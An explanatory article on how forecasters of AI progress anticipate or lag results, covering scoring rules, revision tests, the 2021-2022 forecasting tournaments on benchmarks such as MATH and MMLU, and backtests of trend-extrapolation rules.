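# How forecasters of AI anticipate trends or react to results

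## What separates a forecast that leads the data from one that follows it

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are dated predictions, usually with a number attached, of what AI systems will be able to do or how their use will affect the economy. Research institutes, economists, AI companies, expert panels and volunteers on public forecasting sites make them. Some forecast scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to grade AI systems. Others forecast economic growth, or the arrival year of artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that match people at most kinds of work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, found that expert forecasts of AGI had moved within five years from the middle of the century toward the near term. That shift alone does not show whether forecasters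 anticipated the progress or reacted to it.

A leading forecast uses a trend, a causal model or a stated scenario to project a change before the data show it, while a lagging forecast changes only after results arrive. Lag usually shows up as a run of errors in the same direction, because the forecaster keeps updating too late while the world keeps changing in one direction.

Economic forecasting has a much longer record than AI forecasting, and it includes clear cases of forecasts lagging the data. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) compared forecasts from two panels of professional economists with what happened, using data up to 2016. The average error was close to zero for most quantities, but interest rate forecasts were too high on average, probably, they write, because rates fell for decades while forecasters adjusted only partly.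 Long-run forecasts of US productivity also track the recent past and miss turning points, as Kishor (2026) found in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*.

The same forecasters can lag the data at one time and do well at another. In early 2021 the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, put US inflation over the next year at 2.2%, and it turned out to be 7.3%. *Deep-$\pi^*$* (2026) presents a neural-network estimate of trend inflation that gave 3.8% or 3.9% at that point, depending on the network's design, which was closer but still far too low. When inflation fell again, the professionals did better than the network.

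Leading and lagging indicators are easy to confuse with leading and lagging forecasts, but an indicator is a measured quantity. Building permits are a leading indicator of construction because builders apply for them before they build. Unemployment is a lagging indicator of the economy because firms tend to shed and hire staff after the economy has turned. For AI, Sarma and colleagues suggest watching how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, how systems score on privately held benchmarks, and how much help AI researchers report getting from AI. They consider the degree to which AI speeds up AI research the most important leading indicator of sudden gains. A forecaster can watch a leading indicator closely and still lag by waiting for the event it points to before revising the forecast.

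### Four ways to forecast

The simplest method is the no-change rule, which predicts that a quantity will stay at its last observed value. If x(t) is the value in period t and F(t+1) is the forecast for the next period, then F(t+1) = x(t). Economists call this a random-walk forecast. It needs no theory, and it is hard to beat for quantities that move in no predictable direction.

Partial adjustment moves the old forecast by a fixed fraction of its last error:

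F(t+1) = F(t) + λ(x(t) − F(t))

Here λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the formula becomes the no-change rule, and at λ = 0 the forecast never moves. In between, the forecast is a weighted average of all past values, with older values counting for less. This limits the damage from one freak reading. Few forecasters compute this by hand, but groups of them can behave as if they did. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2008), in *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, found that average forecasts did not fully adjust at once after economic shocks, and that the errors took between six months and a year to halve.

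Trend extrapolation fits a growth rate to past values and continues it. Forecasters of AI often express the rate as a doubling time. The method applies the no-change rule to the growth rate instead of the level, so it leads the data as long as that rate holds and lags when the rate changes. Such a change can be hard to detect. The review *Forecasting* (2020) reports that statistical tests in several advanced economies found no shift in productivity growth until well after the 2007 financial crisis.

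A causal model forecasts a result from the inputs that the forecaster thinks drive it. In AI these inputs are mostly computing power and research labour, and Sarma and colleagues describe a family of models that project from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computation used in training. If an input is about to change, the model can predict the effect before it appears in the results. This approach adds two possible sources of error, because the forecaster can be wrong about the future inputs or about how they affect results. Causal models suit conditional forecasts, which predict one thing on the assumption that another happens, such as the capabilities of AI systems in 2030 if spending on chips stops growing.

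### A quantity that doubles, then stops

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every period until it reaches 32 in period 5 and then stays there. The partial-adjustment forecaster starts with a forecast of 1 and uses λ = 0.5. The trend forecaster multiplies the latest value by the average growth factor over the last four periods, or as many as there are.

| Period | Outcome | No-change rule | Partial adjustment | Trend extrapolation |
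|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 5.4 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 10.7 | 32 |
| 6 | 32 | 32 | 21.3 | 64 |
| 7 | 32 | 32 | 26.7 | 53.8 |
| 8 | 32 | 32 | 29.3 | 45.3 |
| 9 | 32 | 32 | 30.7 | 38.1 |

While the outcome doubles each period, a no-change forecast is always half the outcome. Partial adjustment, which here averages the last forecast and the last outcome, does worse and settles at a third of the outcome. To see why, suppose the forecast has settled at a constant fraction r of the outcome. The next forecast is then (0.5r + 0.5) times the old outcome, and the new outcome is twice the old one, so r = (0.5r + 0.5)/2, which gives r = 1/3. If the forecaster instead puts weight λ on the last outcome and 1 − λ on the last forecast, the forecast ends up too low by a factor of 1 + 1/λ, so a cautious forecaster with λ = 0.2 would settle at a sixth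 of the outcome. More data never closes the gap, because the rule doesn't account for growth.

Trend extrapolation is exact through period 5. For period 6 it gives 64, but the outcome is 32, and it stays too high for three more periods because its growth rate still reflects earlier doublings. The error is larger for longer-range forecasts. A trend forecast made in period 5 for period 8 would be 256, eight times too high, while a no-change forecast would be exactly right. But a no-change forecast made in period 2 for period 5 would be too low by a factor of eight.

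Suppose the quantity doubled each period because someone's budget did, and the budget holder announced in period 4 that spending would be flat after period 5. A causal model that includes the budget would then give 32 for period 6. Without the announcement, the modeller would probably have assumed that the budget would double again and forecast 64, which matches the trend but takes more work to produce.

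### Measuring accuracy

The signed error is the outcome minus the forecast, so it is positive when the forecast was too low. The absolute error drops the sign. Both are necessary, because a forecaster who misses by +10 and then by −10 has an average signed error of zero and an average absolute error of 10. The signed error is more useful for telling whether a forecast leads or lags the data. In early 2021 the professional inflation forecast had a signed error of +5.1 percentage points. In the table above, both the no-change rule and partial adjustment have positive signed errors in every period of growth.

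Raw differences are misleading when a quantity grows by multiples. The no-change forecast's error in the table doubles each period, from 2 to 16, although the forecaster is making the same mistake each time. The base-2 logarithm of outcome over forecast measures the error in doublings, which is +1 every time.

Many AI forecasts are probabilities of events that either happen or don't. The Brier score for one such forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst score, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The log score, in the version where lower is better, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The two scores differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. Someone who gives 90% to an event that fails to happen gets a Brier score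 of 0.81 and a log score of 2.3. At 99%, the Brier score rises only to 0.98, while the log score doubles to 4.6. At 100%, the log score is infinite.

Both scores reward honesty. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q. The second term is used below as a measure of uncertainty.

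A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Checking this takes many resolved questions. With 20 questions at 70%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects 14 to come true, but anything from 10 to 18 would be unsurprising. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Good calibration is also weak evidence that forecasts are useful, since a forecaster who gives every event the historical average can be well calibrated without distinguishing one case from another.

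A forecaster's skill relative to a simple reference is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's average error to the reference's average error. Zero means no better than the reference, 1 means perfect, and a negative number means worse than the reference. Relative to the no-change rule, trend extrapolation has a skill of 1 during the doubling, and partial adjustment settles at −1/3.

Over the whole table, trend extrapolation does worse than a no-change forecast when errors are measured in raw units, but better when they are measured in doublings. In raw units, the absolute errors total about 73 for the trend forecasts and 30 for the no-change forecasts, a skill of −1.4. In doublings, the totals are 2.5 and 4, a skill of about +0.4. Raw errors give most weight to the periods when the quantity is large, which here are the periods after growth stopped. So a claim that one method beat another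 on a fast-growing measure of AI needs to state the unit and use a fair test period. A backtest, which runs a rule on past data using only what people knew at each earlier date, will make trend extrapolation look better than it is if the chosen years contain no stop in growth.

### When a revision counts against a forecaster

A revision is the difference between two forecasts of the same quantity made at different times. Forecasters should revise when they learn something relevant, so a revision need not be an admission of error. But a rational forecaster cannot expect her forecast to rise or fall on average. If she says 30% today and expects, on average, to say 40% next month, she already has grounds for 40% and should say so now. Her forecasts should form a martingale, a sequence in which the expected value of the next forecast, given everything known so far, equals the current one.

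The property holds on average over all possible histories, so a single history can still run in one direction. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the example of a politician who wins only if he gets through the campaign without a gaffe. If three weeks remain and each carries an even chance of a gaffe, the correct probability of victory is 12.5%. It rises to 25% after one week without a gaffe, 50% after two and 100% after three. To an observer who sees only this history, the forecaster seems to have been too low every time and kept revising upwards, as a lagging forecaster would. Yet every probability was correct, and one campaign in eight goes this way.

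Separating lag from bad luck therefore takes many forecasts. The best-known test comes from Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*. They take a group's average forecast and regress its later error on its latest revision:

outcome − F(now) = c + β × (F(now) − F(one period earlier)) + noise

The old and new forecasts refer to the same future date. If the average forecast uses all available information, its errors are unpredictable and β is zero. A positive β means that after an upward revision the outcome tends to be higher still, so the average forecast moved too little. A negative β means that it moved too far. The estimate of β for US inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010 is 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. When the average forecast rose by one point, inflation typically came in 1.2 points above the new forecast.

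One way to interpret that number is to suppose that each quarter a share s of forecasters do not update and the rest move to the best possible forecast. The average forecast then covers a fraction 1 − s of the distance to the best one, and β is the ratio of the remaining distance to the distance covered, s/(1 − s). A β of 1.23 gives s of about 0.55, which would mean that the typical forecaster updates every six to seven months. This is partial adjustment again, but toward the best current forecast rather than the last outcome.

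The forecasters may still be rational. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that the same slope appears if everyone updates all the time but each person sees only a noisy signal. Suppose inflation has jumped from 2% to 6%, and four forecasters get readings of 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. Each knows that readings are unreliable and sensibly moves only halfway from 2% to their own reading, so they forecast 2.5%, 3.5%, 4.5% and 5.5%. The average forecast has risen 2 points to 4% but is still 2 points too low, so it looks sluggish. But none of the four made a mistake, and none could have corrected the average, because survey participants don't see one another's forecasts when they submit their own.

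A third explanation, which gives the same equation, is that forecasters with clients may dislike changing their story every quarter. If they trade accuracy for consistency, β is positive even though they know a more accurate forecast. Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that this accounts for their result, because consumers and financial markets show a similar pattern and have no clients to reassure. β also changes with circumstances. It was lowest around 1983 and 1984, after years of economic turbulence, and rose as the economy calmed. After an obvious shock, the attacks of 11 September 2001, forecasters showed little sluggishness.

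Individual forecasters often overreact to news even when their average underreacts. Bordalo and colleagues ran the regression on both individual and average forecasts for 22 economic and financial series. The averages mostly moved too little, while individuals mostly moved too much, by roughly 50% more than the news justified in their estimates. If each forecaster in the example above moves three quarters of the way toward the reading instead of half, the forecasts become 2.75, 4.25, 5.75 and 7.25. Each person has now overreacted, but the average, at 5%, is still below 6%. So a positive slope in a group's average is no evidence that its members are slow. Individuals did underreact in some series, including short-term interest rates. The strength of the evidence may also matter. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*,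 found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people make too much of weak signals and too little of strong ones.

Errors that are predictable in hindsight may have been unavoidable. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024), in *Learning about the Long Run*, show that even rational forecasters make biased errors, predictable from their own revisions, when they don't know how the economy works and must learn about features of it that emerge slowly. In slides for the same work, Farmer and colleagues (2022) repeat the economist Cieslak's caution that an analyst who finds the pattern afterwards has knowledge that was much harder to get at the time. This applies directly to AI, because nobody has seen the process run before.

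Unlike the regression, Augenblick and Rabin's test doesn't need outcomes, which makes it attractive for questions that will stay open for years. It compares the movement and uncertainty of a forecaster's probabilities for a yes-or-no event. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty at probability p is p(1 − p), the Brier score that an honest forecaster expects to get. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Their example is the chance of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability goes to 50% and then to either 0 or 100%, a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty of 1/4 × 3/4.

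If a forecaster's beliefs move more than her uncertainty falls, she may be overreacting to news or forgetting what she knew before. Too little movement suggests that she underreacts or clings to first impressions. Augenblick and Rabin compared the two quantities for more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. They also studied prices on a large sports-betting exchange, where the two were nearly equal after they removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

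One forecast history with a lot of movement proves very little about whether the forecaster is rational. On a question that starts at 50%, a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, which takes about eleven swings between 25% and 75% to reach. The true cutoff is thought to be nearer 1.31, but this has not been proved. Too little movement in a single history can never show that a forecaster is irrational, because a rational forecast of a candidate's chances may rise only in tiny steps during a long campaign without a gaffe.

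The test has two further limits for forecasts of AI. First, a person who ignores a piece of news, or looks at the evidence only twice a year, still passes, because her probabilities match those of a rational person who received less information. Her forecasts lag the data, but only outcomes and signed errors will show it. Second, the test cannot judge a forecaster who publishes only an expected value, such as an average arrival date, because any sequence of expected values could come from a rational forecaster facing a wide enough range of possible outcomes. An expected date that jumps from 2045 to 2032 and back to 2040 can be judged only against how uncertain the forecaster claimed to be at the start, so the forecast needs to include the spread as well as the date.

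## The forecasting tournaments of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest on AI progress. He required entrants to submit full probability distributions so that he could check their uncertainty as well as their best guesses. They forecast the highest accuracy that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The benchmarks were MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems that Steinhardt's group had released; MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level; Something Something v2, which tests video recognition; and a version of CIFAR-10 that tests how well a system classifies images altered to fool it.

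Entrants used Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over the four years, with more money for the later dates. With 60 to 70 entrants, that came to about $80 per person per benchmark, or $20 per forecast. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the crowd's central forecasts for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Signed error (points) |
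|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more of them only about 5% of the time.

The crowd predicted that the best score on MATH would rise from 6.9% when the contest opened to 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that anyone expected such fast progress, but models reached the score predicted for 2025 three years early. By 2025, the best reported scores on a 500-problem subset of MATH were above 97%.

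The size of the first miss was also partly due to luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, and Google released the result on the day the question closed. If Google had released it a day later, the record for the contest would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have been nearly six points too high.

Steinhardt considered whether his entrants were bad at forecasting. The pay was low, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution they could draw. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who had entered, replied that a better interface might have brought the MMLU result inside his interval, but he was 90% sure the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record and an interest in AI, to forecast MATH in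 2026 using software without that limit. They gave about a one-in-four chance that the top MATH score would be above 50.3% by then, and it reached 50.3% in 2022.

No machine-learning researchers had registered forecasts in 2021, so their accuracy could not be scored. Steinhardt guessed that the typical researcher would have done worse than the crowd, because he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues and the crowd had expected faster progress than he did. One person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI systems could do.

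### Who learned from the first miss

On 17 July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the results, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly lower than he expected, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th, somewhat higher than he expected. The crowd on Metaculus, a public site that combines its users' predictions, gave similar forecasts on the same date and did slightly better because it expected a little more progress.

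The Hypermind forecasters did worst, even though they had an extra month, until mid-August. They corrected their very large error on MATH. Their forecast now included the result, and Steinhardt thought it better than his own. On MMLU, where their error had been moderate, they again forecast too low. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 reached 86.4%, which was far outside their distribution.

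Public forecasts may have lagged for several reasons. A reader asked Steinhardt whether some Hypermind entries were old forecasts that nobody had updated. One entrant thought that Hypermind's traders were less well informed than other forecasters, and that showing the current score on the chart had pulled ignorant traders' forecasts downward. The same entrant stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did. Some of the delay in public forecasts therefore comes from secrecy, and better forecasting would not remove that part.

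For MATH, Steinhardt looked at overall trends but also listed possible sources of improvement and estimated what each might add. He estimated 8 points (perhaps up to 25) from better ways of choosing among many attempted answers, about 5 from training on more mathematical data, and 3 to 5 (perhaps up to 10) from better prompts that make a model write out its reasoning. He expected smaller gains from larger and better-trained models. He found it easy to imagine a total of 14 points. He put the actual gain at 18, and guessed that it came mostly from a larger and better-trained model and from training on worked solutions. He had forgotten that new models would also see more general data, and that they might be worse in some respects than the previous best model.

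The score also depended on the contest rules. The method at the top of Steinhardt's list appeared and added about 10 points, but he excluded it because the researchers had trained on data that the rules did not allow. If he had included it, the record would have been close to 80%, and MATH might have counted as another underestimate. Steinhardt stresses that he had evidence from only two questions.

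### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies ways to improve forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with many nearer events. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 were experts in AI and other fields. They worked through four stages, revising their forecasts as they argued in teams. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive written reasons. For questions too distant to score against actual outcomes, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

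Superforecasters were slow to learn of recent progress on the MATH benchmark. In the first stage, around July, they were 95% sure that the best score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%, though Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict Minerva, and thinks the AI experts may have done better only because they heard about it in time. By the final stage, in October, at least one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. The AI experts' final median forecast for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's.

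In August 2023 Steinhardt used the Metaculus forecast for 2024 to check the participants' final answers early. The Metaculus crowd, which had a further year of information, gave a 25% chance that the MATH result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU result would. It gave a 15% chance for MATH and a 30% chance for MMLU of exceeding the experts' 95th percentile. If forecasters are calibrated, results should exceed their 95th percentile about 5% of the time.

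The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament in September 2025, when 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had put on the AI results. QuALITY is a reading test with long passages. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school pupils at which AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

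| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low on all four questions. How much better the experts look depends on the scoring rule. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a forecast of 8.6% gets 0.84, which are both very poor and fairly close. The log scores, 3.8 and 2.5, are much further apart.

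The Metaculus crowd also overestimated the wait for Olympiad gold. When Minerva's result appeared, a reader of Steinhardt's review remarked that the crowd's expected date had hardly moved, and another answered that it had gone from ten years away to seven. The actual wait was three years, so the crowd had shortened its forecast by three years when it needed to shorten it by seven. The first reader suspected that too few people were forecasting the question for changes in the expected date to mean much.

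### Why the forecasts were low

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. The arguments that Hadshar collects concern the arrival of advanced AI rather than benchmark scores. One was about base rates: past forecasts of advanced AI, including those by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had a poor record. Some participants thought that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. Some dismissed the rapid progress of recent years as a poor guide because it left out the longer history of the field.

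Participants also wrote that making systems bigger might stop working without new breakthroughs, that training data might run out, and that the last stretch before advanced AI might be the hardest. Those who expected faster progress pointed to impressive language models and to the possibility that making systems bigger would keep working. In the dispute over whether AI systems could generalise, they cited Gato, a single system that could perform many different tasks.

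Some teams also doubted that training costs would rise quickly. They defended forecasts of less than $40 million in 2024, less than $110 million in 2030 and at most $200 million in 2050. They argued that costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that recent increases could not last, and that large companies were cutting spending. The experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little.

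The participants also had low expectations for the inputs to models of AI progress. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their answers with the assumptions of Epoch, a research organisation that built a model of when AI might match people at economically transformative work. Epoch assumed a baseline growth rate of 0.21 to 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.6 to 4.5 times a year. The superforecasters' answers implied 0.09 to 0.2 (1.2 to 1.6 times) and the experts' implied 0.15 to 0.23 (1.4 to 1.7 times), so only the experts' range overlapped with Epoch's, and only slightly.

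These arguments were reasonable in 2022, and some evidence supported the charge that Metaculus was too optimistic. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published a review of Metaculus's AI forecasts that cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved questions. That analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that the crowd had expected more progress than occurred.

### Accuracy outside AI

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

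Individual participants did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

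The participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, about 32 and 60 times the actual amount. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on these questions, although they had been more accurate on AI.

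The participants' stated probabilities were also imprecise for unlikely events. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and a 3% chance by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. The AI experts made the same mistake by a wider margin, giving 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100.

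### Do superforecasters lag on AI?

Steinhardt concluded in 2023 that superforecasters still seemed to lag on AI benchmarks compared with other subjects. The 2025 scores fit that view, but the four AI results are weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent, because the same advances in language models raised all of them. If they were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results and the experts' about 1 in 500, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If instead any world in which AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025 also had the three high benchmark scores, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the Olympiad result, and the evidence would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1. The true ratio is between these two figures, probably closer to the lower one.

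Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, so the 2025 scores measure how far off they were at that point, not how they responded to later news. Four low forecasts therefore do not show that a group is slow to react. The evidence of lag comes mainly from the Hypermind crowd's second miss on MMLU.

The difference between the groups may also reflect a general habit rather than knowledge of AI. Experts expected more change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate where change was fast and less accurate where it was slow. On this reading, superforecasters lean toward the status quo in every field, and this happened to make them less accurate on AI. The sample of AI experts was also small, with only five answering one of the long-run AI questions and nine answering another, compared with about 30 superforecasters.

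Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. Steinhardt's entrants overestimated performance on altered images in 2022, and the 2021 analysis of Metaculus found that forecasts there leaned toward too much optimism. In the discussion of his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022*, Lifland cited that analysis to argue against updating strongly on MATH and MMLU, though he thought the two benchmarks were more relevant than the average Metaculus question on AI. His caution was sensible at the time, but later results also exceeded forecasts, as one would expect if the forecasts had been too low for a systematic reason.

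The next group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%. The institute has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can track how their forecasts change.

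## Trend rules tested on past benchmark scores

Tournament forecasters have to wait years to find out how good their methods were, but researchers can test a trend rule immediately by backtesting it on past data. They hide the data after some earlier date, fit the rule to the rest, forecast the hidden values and measure the errors, then repeat with a later date. This can yield thousands of error measurements from a modest amount of data, but the forecasts overlap, so they amount to fewer independent tests than their number suggests.

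Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, backtested a trend rule on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. For each year in turn, they fitted the rule to the six most recent yearly prices up to then and forecast every later year on record, up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in total.

Costs tend to fall by percentages, so the rule works with the logarithm of the cost, y. It is the no-change rule plus a growth rate, which statisticians call a random walk with drift:

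y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the average yearly change over the fitting window to the latest value. Shocks in a random walk are permanent, so after a surprisingly cheap year, every later forecast starts from the lower price. A straight line fitted through all the points would instead treat that year as noise that the next year undoes. Farmer and Lafond got more accurate forecasts with the random walk than with a fitted line, especially over short horizons.

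The forecast goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks pile up, and the forecaster has only an estimate of the drift, whose error grows with every year she projects it. If she estimates the drift from m yearly changes, the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The term τ comes from the shocks and τ²/m from the misjudged drift. The factor in front allows for the fact that she must estimate K too. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so once she forecasts further ahead than the length of her window, the error in the slope matters more than the shocks. Farmer and Lafond estimated K at 0.15 for solar panels. With that value, the formula gives these typical errors, as the factor by which the forecast is too high or too low:

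| Years ahead | Window of 5 changes | Window of 16 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

Actual squared errors were about twice what the formula predicts, so typical errors were about 1.4 times as large as predicted on the logarithmic scale. Farmer and Lafond could match these errors by assuming that shocks come in runs, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. Errors shrank as the window grew, up to the longest window in their main comparison, 16 changes. This is expected if growth rates are fairly stable.

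Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. This makes the rule look better, because they chose which to drop using the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Even so, progress tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

Adding information about causes may not improve forecasts much. Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared it with time-based forecasts and found that the two usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

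### Scores that run out of room

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, but a straight line through scores of 50% and 70% in the first two years gives 110% in the fourth. Forecasters avoid this by extrapolating the score's logit, log(s/(100 − s)) for a score of s percent, which has no upper or lower limit. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) includes the logit among several transformations for predicting a model's missing scores from its known scores.

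If a score rises from 50% in the first year to 70% in the second, its logit rises from 0 to 0.85. Adding 0.85 each year gives 84% in the third year, 93% in the fourth and 97% in the fifth. A straight line in logits is an S-shaped curve in ordinary scores, steepest at 50% and flat at both ends. On the logit scale, a rise from 98% to 99%, which halves the number of mistakes, is about as large as a rise from 50% to 67%.

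That stretching makes the method fragile near the top, where a few questions can change the logit a lot. Some questions have wrong answer keys, so the real ceiling may be below 100%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted curves without fixing the ceiling in advance and estimated it at 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In the example above, a ceiling of 92% lowers the forecast for the fifth year from 97% to about 90%. A ceiling is easiest to estimate after scores have flattened, when there is little left to forecast.

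Forecasting is no easier at the bottom of the curve. When every model scores 2% on a benchmark, it is almost impossible to tell when scores will start to rise steeply. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, credit this point to David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), an early study of whether trend rules work for language models.

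### Tests on language models

Owen forecast scores on BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tasks, from the computing power used in training. Developers often train small models on more data than is efficient because small models are cheaper to run, which makes raw figures for computing power hard to compare. Owen therefore converted each figure to the least computing power that would have trained an equally good model. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), his method succeeded in forecasting aggregate performance but failed on individual tasks. A plausible reason is that models master different tasks at different times, and averaging over many tasks smooths out the jumps.

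Pimpale and colleagues tested six rules. Two predict a benchmark score directly with an S-shaped curve, one from a model's release date and the other from its training compute. The remaining four extend a measure of general ability along a straight line, then convert it to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. That measure is either PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the difference between models, or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

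Pimpale and colleagues used data on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each rule to the earliest group and forecast the next group's scores. They then added that group to the fitting data and repeated the process. They counted errors only for frontier models, meaning those that no earlier or smaller model had beaten. The table gives the root mean square error, in percentage points. This measure weights large misses more than a plain average does.

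| Route to the benchmark score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicts benchmark scores well only for frontier models. When the test included weaker models, date alone was the worst of four predictors, with an error of 14.6 points, compared with 6.8 for an already known PC-1 score. This makes sense because developers release mediocre models all the time.

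The differences between the rules in this backtest could easily be chance, because some test periods were as short as two months and the frontier contains few models. Also, none of the six rules is a no-change forecast. Over two months the best score may hardly move, so an error of 8 points might be no better than assuming it stays the same.

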